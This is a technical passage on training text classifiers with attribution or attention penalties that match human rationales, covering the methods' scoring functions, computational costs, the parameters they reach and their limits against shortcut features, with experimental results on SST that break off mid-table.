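The attribution methods described so far can be used to inspect a classifier after training. Using an attribution as a training penalty takes more work, because the software has to compute it for every training text and then determine how each of the network's parameters affects it.

### From forbidden features to human rationales

Training on people's reasons is older than the transformer. In 2007, Zaidan and colleagues used annotators' rationales to train support vector machines, a simpler kind of classifier, to judge sentiment. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, turned the idea into a penalty on the gradients of a neural network. A person supplies a mask A, with a 1 for each input feature that should not matter and a 0 for the rest. Training then adds this term to the task loss:

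λ Σ_d (A_d · ∂/∂x_d Σ_c log p_c)²

Here x_d is input feature d and p_c is the probability of class c. The penalty pushes the gradient towards zero at the masked features and does not apply to the others. Ross and colleagues chose not to require large gradients at relevant features, because these gradients should often be small far from the decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

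The logarithms affect where the penalty is strong. With two classes, the sum of the log probabilities changes at a rate of 1 − 2p with respect to the difference between the class scores, where p is the predicted probability of one class. The penalty is therefore strongest when the classifier is confident, where the gradient of p itself nearly vanishes, but it disappears at p = 0.5.

The penalty was meant to stop networks from using shortcuts. In one experiment, every training image of a handwritten digit had a grey square in a corner, and the shade of the square depended on the digit. In the test images the shades were random. Without the penalty, the network's accuracy was 55%, compared with 96% for the same network on ordinary digits. Penalising attribution to the squares brought accuracy back to the level for ordinary digits.

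Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, wanted to prevent a classifier of toxic comments from treating identity terms as insults. Their ordinary network gave "I am gay" a toxicity probability of 0.915 and "I am straight" one of 0.085. They computed integrated gradients for the toxic class and added the penalty

λ Σₖ (aₖ − tₖ)²

where aₖ is the attribution of word k and tₖ is its target. The target was 0 for a list of identity terms, and all other words were exempt. After training, the two probabilities were 0.141 and 0.144. Accuracy on ordinary comments rose slightly, from 95.5% to 95.8%, whereas replacing every identity term with one special token lowered it to 93.9%. When training data were scarce, Liu and Avci also used the formula in the other direction, with a target of 1 for a list of toxic words.

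Both of these penalties use gradients. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, instead used contextual decomposition, which works from the input upwards and splits each layer's output into a part due to a chosen group of inputs and a part due to everything else. Their penalty is the absolute difference between the group's final score and its target. In a test on film reviews, they inserted "text" into every positive training review and "video" into every negative one. A recurrent network trained on these reviews reached 56.6% accuracy on unmodified reviews, and penalising the two words raised this to 75.4%.

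In most of these experiments, the researchers knew the shortcut and specified it in the penalty. A human rationale sets a low attribution target for every unmarked word, so it would cover the "film" shortcut even if nobody had noticed it, but it also covers many harmless words.

Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021), in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, applied such targets to attention in BERT. In their task, the model decides whether a premise supports a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Models often exploit quirks of wording in the hypothesis, and the penalty was meant to direct them to the words people used in their explanations. It covers the attention from the CLS position in the last layer:

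(λ/H) Σₕ Σₖ (aₕₖ − tₖ)²

Here aₕₖ is the weight that head h puts on token k, and H is the number of penalised heads. Stacey and colleagues tested the penalty on one head at a time, then applied it to the three heads where it helped most.

Pruthi and colleagues had earlier penalised the average over all heads, which is a weaker constraint than penalising each head separately. If one head attends only to "truly" and another only to "wonderful", their average matches a target of one half for each word, although neither head does. Accuracy on the main test set was 89.77% without a penalty, 89.99% with an adaptation of Pruthi and colleagues' method and 90.17% with the penalty on separate heads. The two methods also used different scoring functions, so the choice of heads may not explain the difference in accuracy. There is still no standard choice of heads, and according to Herrewijnen, Nguyen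 and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, some studies penalise every head in every layer, while others penalise only the last layer or a few heads.

Another approach trains a second network to pick out the important words. In *REFER* (Ghasemi Madani and Minervini, 2023), this network selects a fixed percentage of the words for the classifier. The loss that compares the selection with human rationales acts on the second network's scores, so it does not penalise an attribution computed from the classifier.

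### One training step

Suppose the training set contains "a truly wonderful film" with the label positive and the rationale 0, 1, 1, 0. With a penalty on top-layer attention, and leaving out the special tokens, one step goes as follows:

1. The classifier gives the positive class a probability of 0.8, so the task loss is −ln 0.8 = 0.223.
2. The software computes the attribution for the correct label. Suppose the scores are 0.05, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.30, as in the earlier AUC example.
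3. It divides the rationale by the number of marked words, which gives the target 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.
4. A scoring function measures the mismatch. The mean absolute difference is 0.175.
5. With λ = 1, the total loss is 0.223 + 0.175 = 0.398.
6. Backpropagation computes the gradient of the total loss with respect to every parameter, and the optimiser changes the parameters slightly to reduce it.

In practice, each step averages the losses over a batch of texts. At test time the classifier receives only the text, without a rationale.

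For gradient-based attributions, it matters that the second step uses the correct label. If the classifier wrongly predicted "negative", an attribution for the predicted class would show which words supported that mistake. Matching it to the rationale would train the network to treat "truly wonderful" as evidence for a negative review. Attention weights aren't specific to a class, so the choice of label doesn't affect them.

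The weight λ is hard to choose. Researchers usually pick the settings that give the best results on held-out data, but that data often contains the same shortcut as the training data, so this selects a weak penalty that leaves the shortcut in place. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the two losses are about equally large. This gave them a λ of 1,000 in most experiments, while Liu and Avci used 1,000,000 for identity terms and Stacey and colleagues used 1 for BERT. These values are not comparable, because the size of the explanation loss depends on the attribution method and the scoring function. Constrained training avoids choosing λ by holding the penalty below a fixed bound.

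### Scoring functions

Joshi and colleagues compare six scoring functions. With aₖ for the attribution of token k, tₖ for its target and n for the number of tokens, the main four are:

- squared error: (1/n) Σₖ (aₖ − tₖ)²
- absolute error: (1/n) Σₖ |aₖ − tₖ|
- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: (1/n) Σₖ tₖ ln(tₖ/aₖ)
- order loss: Σ min(aₖ/M − 1, 0)², summed over the marked tokens, where M is the highest score of any unmarked token

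The other two losses, Huber and binary cross-entropy, add little here. With the settings used, Huber loss is half the squared error when all scores lie between 0 and 1. Binary cross-entropy, in the form given, differs from KL divergence only by a term that doesn't depend on the model, so both lead to the same updates.

The table applies the four functions to two attributions for the example review. Attribution A comes from the training step. Attribution B assigns 0.05 to "a", 0.10 to "truly", 0.80 to "wonderful" and 0.05 to "film".

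| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.046 | 0.064 |
| Absolute error | 0.175 | 0.200 |
| KL divergence | 0.128 | 0.142 |
| Order loss | 0.111 | 0 |
| Rationale AUC | 75 | 100 |

B ranks both marked words above both unmarked ones, so its order loss is zero. A ranks "film" above "truly", yet the other three functions give A a lower loss because B divides its scores so unevenly between "truly" and "wonderful". Even if a classifier had already learned to rely on "wonderful", those three functions would still push it towards "truly".

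Absolute error gives a gradient of the same size for every score that misses its target, while squared error gives larger gradients for larger gaps. KL divergence has no direct term for unmarked words. It lowers their scores only because attention weights must add up to 1. It grows without limit as the score of a marked word approaches zero, and it is undefined for the negative scores that gradient × input often produces.

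For a single attention head, the derivative of the KL divergence with respect to each attention logit is aₖ − tₖ, apart from the factor 1/n. In attribution A, this is −0.30 for "truly" and 0.30 for "film", so the update raises the logit for "truly" and lowers the logit for "film" by the same amount. The derivative for squared error has an extra factor of aₖ, so if a marked word has almost no attention, squared error hardly changes its logit, however wrong the weight is. Stacey and colleagues got better results with squared error, even though this reasoning suggests that KL divergence should work better for attention. Joshi and colleagues found that the best function depends on the task, and Herrewijnen and colleagues found that no function was best overall.

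### From a binary rationale to a target

A rationale of ones and zeros can't serve directly as a target for attention, because attention weights add up to 1. Two solutions are common. Stacey et al. and Ferreira et al. divide by the number of marked words, as in the training step, while Herrewijnen et al. apply a softmax to the ones and zeros. If "hate" is the only marked word in "I hate this movie", the softmax gives it a target of 0.475 and each of the other words 0.175. Even a perfect match would leave more than half of the attention on unmarked words, so this target is much less strict than the first.

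Stacey and colleagues also built targets from explanations that people wrote in their own words. In one example, the premise describes a wet brown dog swimming towards a camera, and the hypothesis describes a dog sleeping in its bed. The annotator explained that a dog can't be sleeping while it swims. Apart from common function words, this explanation shares "dog" with both sentences, "swims" with the premise and "sleeping" with the hypothesis. The four matching tokens in the two sentences each get a target of 0.25.

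Giving every marked word the same weight is a strong assumption. A binary mark shows only that a word belongs to the reason, so an annotator who marked "dog" and "sleeping" hasn't said that they matter equally. People often mark whole phrases because single words read oddly. If someone marked all of "a truly wonderful film", the target would be 0.25 for every word, including "a". Each word's target also depends on how many words the annotator marked, because the total is divided among them. "Wonderful" gets a target of 0.5 in a two-word rationale and 0.1 in a ten-word one.

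Some scoring functions avoid this assumption. Order loss requires only that every marked word score higher than every unmarked one, which Joshi and colleagues consider useful when rationales contain errors. Herrewijnen and colleagues also test a loss that adds up the attention on unmarked words and divides by n. This loss is 0.088 for attribution A and 0.025 for B, and it does not depend on how attention is divided among the marked words.

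Special tokens create another difficulty. Annotators never mark the separator, so its target is zero if the penalty includes it. As described earlier, BERT's heads seem to attend to the separator when their usual function doesn't apply. Penalising every head would discourage this in all of them, which is a reason to penalise only a few.

The targets get smaller as texts get longer. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly and half of the words are marked. The squared differences add up to 0.25 for a four-word review but only 0.00125 for an 800-word review, even though the mismatch is proportionally the same. The absolute differences add up to 1 in both cases. Dividing by n, as in the formulas above, shrinks both losses more for the long review than for the short one. A value of λ that suits short snippets may therefore have almost no effect on full-length reviews.

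Ferreira and colleagues keep the ones and zeros as the target for gradient × input scores, which have no fixed total. Every marked word then has a target score of 1, so longer rationales have a higher target total. If every score were zero, the mean absolute error would equal the share of marked words, about a third on SST. A network that starts with large gradients could therefore lower the loss considerably by shrinking them all, without ranking the marked words any higher.

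### What a penalty costs

An attention penalty adds little computation because the forward pass already computes the attention weights. The only extra step is comparing them with the target before the usual backward pass. Attention rollout needs some extra matrix products but no new kind of derivative.

A gradient × input penalty is more expensive because the attribution is itself made from a gradient. The score of token k is aₖ = xₖ · ∂s/∂xₖ, where xₖ is its embedding and s is the class score. To reduce the penalty, training needs to know how this score depends on each parameter θ. For any parameter outside the embeddings,

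∂aₖ/∂θ = xₖ · ∂²s/∂θ∂xₖ

The last factor is a mixed second derivative, which describes how the gradient at token k changes with θ. For a model with one input and one parameter, s = θx², the gradient with respect to x is 2θx, so gradient × input is 2θx². The mixed second derivative is 2x, and multiplying it by x gives 2x², the rate at which the attribution changes with θ. At x = 3, raising θ by 0.01 therefore raises the attribution by 0.18.

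The software can compute the penalty's gradient without a full table of second derivatives, which for BERT would be far too large to store. If cₖ is the derivative of the explanation loss with respect to aₖ, the penalty's gradient equals the gradient of the single number Σₖ cₖaₖ with every cₖ held constant. One training step then takes a forward pass, a backward pass to the embeddings to get the attribution, and another backward pass through both of those computations. The software must keep the intermediate results of the first backward pass, which ordinary training can discard.

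Rieger and colleagues measured training time and memory on a small image network. An epoch, which is one pass through the training data, took 4.7 seconds without a penalty and 11.2 seconds with Ross and colleagues' gradient penalty. Peak memory rose from 0.027 to 0.046 gigabytes. A contextual decomposition penalty took 17.1 seconds and 0.068 gigabytes, even though it needs no second derivatives and Rieger and colleagues present it as the more efficient choice. It uses fewer computing resources than gradient penalties when only the last layers are trained, because the software doesn't need gradients for the frozen layers.

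Rieger and colleagues also object that gradient penalties require every part of the network to be twice differentiable. This is less restrictive in practice than it sounds. Ross and colleagues used networks with ReLU, which returns zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its slope jumps at zero and is constant elsewhere, but the penalty can still adjust the weights, because changing a weight in another layer changes the gradient at the input. BERT's softmax and GELU are smooth, so they meet the requirement.

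Integrated gradients multiplies the computation by the number of points along the path. Liu and Avci's training time rose from 1 minute to 6 with 10 points and to 30 with 50 points. They also treated the embeddings along the path as constants in the penalty, partly because second derivatives for the embedding matrix were slow to compute. The penalty therefore didn't update the embeddings directly, although the task loss still did. Joshi and colleagues chose gradient × input because it needs only one backward pass per text to compute the attribution.

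ALTI and DecompX also avoid second derivatives, but they split each position's vector into pieces that need a lot of memory. A text of 1,024 tokens has about a million pieces in each layer. At 768 numbers per piece and four bytes per number, DecompX's pieces take about 3.2 gigabytes per layer. For analysis, the software can discard one layer's pieces once it has computed the next layer's. Training would have to keep every layer's pieces for the backward pass. For a single text and 12 layers, that is almost 39 gigabytes, not counting the wider vectors inside the feed-forward networks.

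For this practical reason, Ferreira and colleagues trained only with top-layer attention, rollout and gradient × input, and used ALTI and DecompX to analyse the results. Training with ALTI or DecompX might be possible on short texts, since the same pieces take up only about 23 megabytes over all the layers for a 25-token SST review.

### Attribution as a weight in reinforcement learning

Recent work on large language models also uses attributions in training, but for a different purpose. In reinforcement learning on maths problems, a model writes a long solution and receives a reward if the final answer is correct. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several solutions to each problem and compares each solution's reward with the group's average. The result, called the advantage, is the same for every token in a solution, including tokens that made no difference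 to the answer.

Attributions can distribute this credit more selectively. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, trace attention from the final answer back through the solution and give more weight to the 40% of tokens with the highest flow. *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* (2025) had already raised the advantages of tokens selected using attention patterns. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) measures how much each token influences the model's final answer, either by changing tokens or by using gradients. It redistributes the advantage among the solution's tokens because simply multiplying it by token weights can make some solutions count more than others in the update.

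Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, start from a reward model that scores steps of reasoning. They estimate how much the reward R would fall if a neutral token replaced token k:

(xₖ − x₀) · ∂R/∂xₖ

Here x₀ is the neutral token's embedding. This is gradient × input with a baseline. It takes one forward and one backward pass, whereas replacing each token in turn would take one forward pass per token.

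None of these methods compares the attribution with a human rationale. Training with an explanation penalty tries to change the attributions. The reinforcement learning method of Dong and colleagues instead computes them after sampling the solutions and uses them to scale the update, which requires no second derivatives. The reward still depends on the answer, and the model is not rewarded for making its attributions look more human.

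The weights can still be wrong if the attribution mostly tracks token position, as attention flow did in the earlier tests on Qwen3, because early tokens would then get extra credit regardless of what they contributed. Dong and colleagues use a modified form of flow, which may not have this fault. The reported gains are modest so far. In *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), weighting tokens by attribution raised a vision-language model's average score on eight benchmarks from 63.99 with ordinary GRPO to 65.27, with slight losses on two.

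## Which parts of the model a penalty can change

An explanation penalty can change a parameter only if the attribution depends on that parameter. Top-layer attention, rollout and gradient × input depend on different parts of the network, so penalties on them train different parts. The task loss trains every part, including those the penalty doesn't affect, and the model can keep using a shortcut through those parts.

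### The recursive term in rollout

Rollout builds the attributions of layer l from those of the layer below, as Rₗ = ÂₗRₗ₋₁. For any parameter θ, the product rule gives

∂Rₗ/∂θ = (∂Âₗ/∂θ) Rₗ₋₁ + Âₗ (∂Rₗ₋₁/∂θ)

The first term is the effect of θ on the attention weights of layer l. The second is its effect on the attributions of all the layers below, and it contains the same two terms for layer l − 1, and so on down to layer 1. A rollout penalty therefore has a separate term for the attention weights of every layer. Ferreira and colleagues derive a more general version of this formula and note that a penalty on top-layer attention has no such recursive term, so they expect a global penalty to limit a classifier's use of unmarked words more strongly than a top-layer penalty would.

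A penalty on the top layer's attention also trains the layers below it. The top layer computes its attention weights from the hidden states after layer 11, which depend on every parameter below, so backpropagation carries the penalty's gradient into all the lower layers. This gradient measures only how a lower layer affects the top layer's attention. For example, if layer 5 could make the vector at "wonderful" a better match for the CLS query in layer 12, the penalty would train it to do so. Whether that vector contains information about "wonderful" or about "film" affects the penalty only through this match.

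### The penalty on three tokens

In the earlier three-token example, the CLS position attends only to the rationale word r in the top layer, and r attends to another word s in the bottom layer. Suppose r now puts a weight of m on s and 1 − m on itself. The penalty is the mean absolute error against a target of 1 for r and 0 for CLS and s.

Top-layer attention matches the target exactly, so its penalty is 0 for every m. Even at m = 1, when attention fills r's position entirely with content from s, the penalty gives the network no reason to change. Rollout gives CLS 0.5, r 0.5 − 0.25m and s 0.25m, so its penalty is

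(0.5 + (0.5 + 0.25m) + 0.25m) / 3 = (1 + 0.5m) / 3

The slope is 1/6, so training lowers m. Penalising attention from the CLS position in both layers would not lower m, because m describes where r attends.

Training changes m through the attention logits, which adds a factor of m(1 − m) to the slope. At m = 0.5, the slope with respect to the logit of s is 0.042, but at m = 0.99 it is only 0.0017. So a rollout penalty can take a long time to move a head that already attends almost entirely to the wrong word.

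So far the top layer's attention has been fixed. In a real network it would respond to m, because m changes the vector at r's position and therefore its key. Suppose the CLS query matches content from s better than content from r, so that the top-layer logit is 1 + 2m for r's position and 0 for the other two. In the bottom layer, CLS and s attend only to themselves. The penalties are then:

| m | Top-layer attention, fixed | Rollout, fixed | Top-layer attention, responding to m | Rollout, responding to m |
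|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.283 | 0.475 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.417 | 0.142 | 0.470 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.060 | 0.515 |

The top-layer penalty now falls as m rises. Training on it moves more content from s into r, because this draws the top layer's attention to r's position. The scores look better even though the classifier depends more on the unmarked word. Rollout creates the same incentive, but its recursive term counteracts this effect, and its penalty is lowest at about m = 0.29.

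### How much each layer matters to rollout

The recursive term gives every layer a direct gradient, but the layers don't affect rollout equally. Suppose every layer except layer l spreads its attention uniformly over the text, and in layer l every position moves all its attention from position s to position r. Multiplying out the matrices shows that r's rollout score at the CLS position rises by 2⁻ˡ, which is 1/2 for layer 1 and 1/4096 for layer 12. By the top layer, uniform attention and the residual term have made the attributions of all positions nearly the same, so it hardly matters which position CLS attends to.

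In such a network, a rollout penalty would mostly train the attention of the lowest layers, while a penalty on the top layer would directly train only that layer's attention. Trained heads don't spread their attention evenly, so the difference between layers is probably smaller in practice. The calculation also leaves out each layer's indirect effect on the attention weights above it.

### Which parameters receive a gradient

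The table shows which parameters of a 12-layer BERT classifier a penalty can change. The entries follow from the attribution formulas, not from measurements. A parameter is "direct" if it helps compute the attention weights or gradients in its own layer's attribution formula, and "indirect" if it affects the attribution only by changing the hidden states from which later layers compute their attention weights.

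| Parameters | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query and key matrices, layer 12 | direct | direct | direct |
| Query and key matrices, layers 1–11 | indirect | direct and indirect | direct |
| Value matrices and output projections, layer 12 | none | none | direct |
| Value matrices and output projections, layers 1–11 | indirect | indirect | direct |
| Feed-forward network, layer 12 | none | none | direct |
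| Feed-forward networks, layers 1–11 | indirect | indirect | direct |
| Embeddings | indirect | indirect | direct |
| Classification head | none | none | direct, for the labelled class |

Neither attention penalty trains the top layer's value matrices, its feed-forward network or the classification head. Only the task loss trains these parts, which determine what the classifier does with the content it has attended to. Kamp and colleagues penalise attention in the last layer because it is closest to the prediction, but the parts after that layer's attention weights can still adapt to the changes the penalty makes.

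A penalty on gradient × input can change almost every parameter because the class score's gradient depends on every weight matrix. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (2019) describes the computation as a network of twice the usual depth, with the forward pass followed by the backward pass. Each weight matrix appears twice, once in computing the score and once in computing its gradient. One parameter the penalty can't change is the classification head's bias, a constant added to the class score that drops out of the gradient.

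The activation function can also affect which parameters a penalty reaches. In a network with ReLU, the plain gradient of a class score stays the same when a hidden value changes slightly, unless the change switches a unit on or off. A penalty on this gradient therefore sends no gradient to the biases. The penalty of Ross and colleagues reaches the biases because it uses the gradient of the log probabilities, which changes with the probabilities.

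ReLU causes a more serious problem when the attribution starts from a hidden layer. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) split a model into an encoder, which produces the hidden state, and a readout, which turns it into a score. They penalise how strongly the readout responds to an unwanted concept, such as an applicant's gender in a model that screens résumés. If the readout uses ReLU, a penalty on its plain gradient can't change the encoder, because small changes in the hidden state leave that gradient unchanged. Multiplying the gradient by the hidden state makes the attribution depend on the encoder again.

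A penalty that changes only the readout may be enough. Fel and colleagues distinguish representing a concept from relying on it, and only reliance is a problem for a résumé screener that should ignore gender. After they trained models with their penalties, a new linear probe (a simple classifier that reads hidden states) could still recover the concept in most settings. By the same reasoning, a text classifier can keep information about "film" in its hidden states without using it to predict the label.

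### Detached attention weights in training

A penalty on relevance scores computed with the rules of Ali and colleagues also reaches most of the network, but it can have no effect on the query and key matrices. Their implementation detaches the attention weights, so the software treats them as constants. This is harmless when explaining a finished classifier, but in training it also stops the penalty's gradient from passing through the attention weights to the parameters that produced them.

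For a single head that feeds directly into the class score, let vⱼ = xⱼW_V be the value vector at position j and g the gradient of the score with respect to the head's output. The relevance of token j is

Rⱼ = aⱼ (vⱼ · g)

The query and key matrices affect Rⱼ only through the attention weight aⱼ. If the software detaches aⱼ, ∂Rⱼ/∂W_Q and ∂Rⱼ/∂W_K are zero. If it detaches the attention weights in every layer, no gradient from the penalty reaches any query or key matrix, because these matrices affect the hidden states only through those weights. The penalty can still change the value matrices, the feed-forward networks, the embeddings and the classification head. It can make the vector at "film" contribute less, but it can't directly train a head to stop attending there.

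In the earlier two-word example, "wonderful" and "film" had the numbers 2 and −1, and treating the attention weights as constant gave them scores of 1.905 and −0.047. Raising the query from 1 to 1.01 raises the score of "wonderful" by about 0.0027. With the weights detached, the software computes this rate of change as zero, so the penalty's gradient misses the query's effect on the score.

The task loss needs an ordinary forward pass without detaching the attention weights, or nothing will train the query and key matrices. Another option is to hold the attention weights constant in the first backward pass, which computes the attribution, but keep their connection to the parameters for the second. This gives the same attributions, and the penalty can also change the query and key matrices. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli,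 2024) does something similar for image networks with ReLU. It modifies how the backward pass handles each ReLU so that the relevance maps remain differentiable and can be used in a training penalty.

AttnLRP avoids the problem because it propagates relevance through the softmax, so a penalty on it can train where heads attend. Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, use it to train vision transformers to rely on parts of an object, such as a bird's beak and wings, instead of the background. They chose relevance propagation partly because it conserves the class score, but AttnLRP does this poorly. In a test on vision transformers, *HiLRP* found that AttnLRP kept only 0.29 of the total relevance, compared with 0.82 when attention weights were treated as constant.

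A penalty that reaches more parameters can also damage the classifier in more ways. Elisha and colleagues report that training on the relevance maps alone produced maps close to the true outlines of objects but severely reduced accuracy. They therefore add a loss that keeps the model's predictions close to the original ones.

### What the attribution omits

A penalty can't remove a shortcut that its attribution does not measure. Suppose a head in the top layer puts 0.95 of its attention on "wonderful", where the value is 0, and 0.05 on "film", where the value is 20. The head's output is 1, all of it from "film". A top-layer attention penalty would still be low, and so might a rollout penalty if the lower layers mix little. Neither penalty depends on the top layer's value matrix, so the task loss could produce such values without increasing either one.

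Gradient × input would detect these values, but its result depends on which output is differentiated. Softmax computes probabilities from only the differences between class scores, so adding the same function of the input to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that this can change the gradient of each class score arbitrarily. A penalty on gradient × input for the labelled class's score could therefore fall to zero without any change in the predictions.

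For example, a training set might contain "film" only in positive reviews and "movie" only in negative ones. A classifier could learn to lower the negative score by 1 when a review contains "film", and the positive score by 1 when it contains "movie". In every training review, the shortcut word has no effect on the score of the correct class, so its attribution is zero. But it still shifts the difference between the scores by 1 in favour of the correct label. If some negative reviews also contained "film", the penalty would apply to the shortcut in those reviews.

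Bassi and colleagues raise the same problem for image classifiers, where a mark in the background can lower the scores of the wrong classes without affecting the score of the right one. The original version of their method penalised one relevance map per class. One newer version saves time by explaining ln(p/(1 − p)) instead, where p is the probability of a single class. With two classes, this equals the difference between their scores, which the shortcut in the example does change. Penalising the score difference is a simple improvement for a sentiment classifier and takes no more computation than penalising one score.

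### Behaviour between the training texts

Penalising an attribution on the training texts may not constrain the classifier on other texts, even if the attribution leaves nothing out. Gradient penalties have this problem because a gradient describes only the effect of small changes to an input, while replacing a word is a large change.

Suppose the positive score contains the term 3t² − 2t³, where t is the position on the straight line from the embedding of "movie" (t = 0) to the embedding of "film" (t = 1). Replacing "movie" with "film" raises the score by 1, but the term's slope, 6t − 6t², is zero at both ends. Every training text contains one of the two words, so the gradient along this line is zero in every text, and a penalty on it would also be zero. Integrated gradients with "movie" as the baseline would give "film" an attribution of 1, because it averages the slope along the whole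 line.

*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) reports the same problem in a trained network. The network classified points in a plane and was supposed to ignore the vertical coordinate. With a gradient penalty, the boundary between the classes was almost vertical at every training point but curved in between, so the vertical coordinate still affected the result. Adding a strong penalty on the size of the network's weights straightened the boundary.

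They also prove a related result for Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over smooth functions. Even if the derivative with respect to an irrelevant feature is zero at every training point, the function can still change when that feature changes. Their lower bound on the function's change is proportional to the change in the feature and to a number that is larger for functions that vary quickly. Making the whole function smoother reduces the bound but also makes the function less responsive to relevant features. The theorem doesn't cover neural networks directly, though the two-dimensional experiment agrees with it.

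The alternative that Heo and colleagues propose is to change the irrelevant features during training and require the correct label anyway. In its strongest form, the software searches for the change that hurts the classifier most:

task loss on the original input + α × worst task loss when the irrelevant features change by up to κ

This tests the prediction over a whole region without using an attribution. Heo and colleagues prove an upper bound on how much an irrelevant feature can still affect the result. The bound shrinks as training covers more of that feature's range, even if the function becomes no smoother.

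They compared the methods on three image tasks, each with a known shortcut. The table shows accuracy in percent for the group of images on which each model did worst:

| | Digits beside a decoy | Diseased leaves | Skin cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss only | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| Worst-case changes | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| Both | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |

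Worst-case changes did better than the gradient penalty on all three tasks, and combining the two helped greatly on the digits. In the digit images, the decoy fills half the picture and each of its pixels reveals the label, so the search has too many features to cover at once. Heo and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a linear model that has D irrelevant features, each equal to the label, and one relevant feature, equal to the label plus noise with variance 1/K. Training with random noise on the irrelevant features gives them a combined weight of D/(D + K). If D = 90 and K = 10, 90% of the model's output still comes from the irrelevant features.

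The gradient penalty failed differently on the digits. It reduced the gradients for the decoy to almost nothing, but it also reduced the gradients for the digit. The typical decoy gradient was still 26% as large as the typical digit gradient, compared with 5% in a network trained with a method that bounds the effect of all changes within a range.

Bassi and colleagues observed the same shrinking on photographs of 120 dog breeds, with a number added to the background that revealed the breed. A network trained with the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues scored an AUC of 0.941 on test images with the number and 0.569 without it, where 0.5 is chance. It had reduced its penalty mainly by making all its gradients smaller. A network trained with a penalty on two relevance maps, which together covered all the class scores, scored 0.905 with or without the number. A network trained with a gradient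 × input penalty did not train properly on this task and scored 0.55, although the same penalty had worked on small images of digits.

All of this evidence comes from networks trained on images and simple points, and none of them were BERT classifiers. Text may be harder in one respect, since an 800-word review can have hundreds of unmarked words, each with 768 numbers in its embedding. Replacing unmarked words during training would be the closest equivalent of Heo and colleagues' method. It would also require more trust in the rationales. If an annotator marked "wonderful" in "not a wonderful film" but forgot "not", the software would replace a word that determines the label.

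## Whether penalised models rely more on the rationale words

We can work out from the formulas which parts of a network a penalty can change, but not what it actually changes in a trained text classifier. Ferreira and colleagues tested this by training classifiers with a penalty on one attribution method, the guided attribution, and then examining them with other, non-guided methods. If training makes a classifier depend more on rationale words such as "truly wonderful", the non-guided attributions should also shift towards those words. If only the guided attribution shifts, the classifier may be relying on the same words as before.

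### The classifiers and their attributions

Ferreira and colleagues fine-tuned BigBird-RoBERTa, a version of RoBERTa for long texts, on 6,920 SST reviews of about 25 tokens each. They guided top-layer attention, rollout or gradient × input, using mean absolute error as the penalty. For the checks, they added ALTI, and DecompX both with and without the classification head. They trained each version with 15 random seeds.

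They take the absolute values of signed scores, so a word that strongly lowers the class score ranks as high as one that strongly raises it. They also rescale each text's gradient × input scores so that their squares sum to 1. This prevents the problem mentioned earlier, where shrinking every gradient lowers the penalty.

The software treats top-layer attention differently, multiplying the weights by 100 and applying another softmax before comparing them with the target. This greatly exaggerates small differences, so the attention penalty can become very small while the CLS position still attends mostly to unmarked words. For example, a 25-token review might have 5 marked tokens with an attention weight of 0.08 each and 20 unmarked tokens with 0.03 each. The unmarked tokens receive 60% of the attention, but after the rescaling the marked ones have 97% of the total and the penalty is close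 to zero.

### Joint and constrained training

Joint training adds the penalty to the task loss with a fixed weight λ. Ferreira and colleagues tried 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4 and chose the settings with the lowest task loss, which gave λ = 1 for all three guided attributions.

Constrained training puts a limit b on the penalty instead:

minimise the task loss, subject to explanation loss ≤ b

A standard way to do this is to minimise

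task loss + μ × (explanation loss − b)

and to adjust the weight μ during training. It rises while the explanation loss is above b and falls, though never below zero, once the loss is under b.

To choose b, Ferreira and colleagues first trained three models per guided attribution on the explanation loss alone. They set the validation bound to the average of the lowest validation losses, and the training bound to about 1.5 times the average of the lowest training losses. For rollout, the validation bound was 0.031 and the training bound was 0.030. From each constrained run, they kept the checkpoint with the lowest task loss among those whose explanation loss was less than 1.1 times the validation bound. This threshold is very strict, because a checkpoint must match the rationales almost as closely as the network can. None of the joint runs matched them closely enough to qualify.

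| Guided attribution | Explanation loss only | Joint | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-layer attention | 0.030 | 0.040 | 0.034 |
| Rollout | 0.032 | 0.064 | 0.033 |
| Gradient × input | 0.349 | 0.432 | 0.358 |

The table shows the explanation loss on SST validation data. Joint training got fairly close to the minimum with attention, but with rollout it stopped at twice the minimum because λ, the weight on the explanation loss, was too small. When Ferreira and colleagues raised λ as far as 100, the explanation loss reached its minimum with both methods, but the task loss rose, more with rollout than with attention. The two kinds of training therefore differ mainly in how much weight they give the explanation loss.

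Constrained training with gradient × input was unstable. Only about one run in three lowered both losses, so Ferreira and colleagues had to train extra models to report 15. The results for this version are probably better than those of a typical run.

### Rationale AUCs on SST

These are the average rationale AUCs on SST validation data. The rows show how the model was trained, and the columns show the method used to examine it.

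| | Attention | Rollout | Gradient × input | ALTI | DecompX with head | DecompX without head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 58.5 | 57.5 |
| Joint, attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 58.4 | 57.8 |
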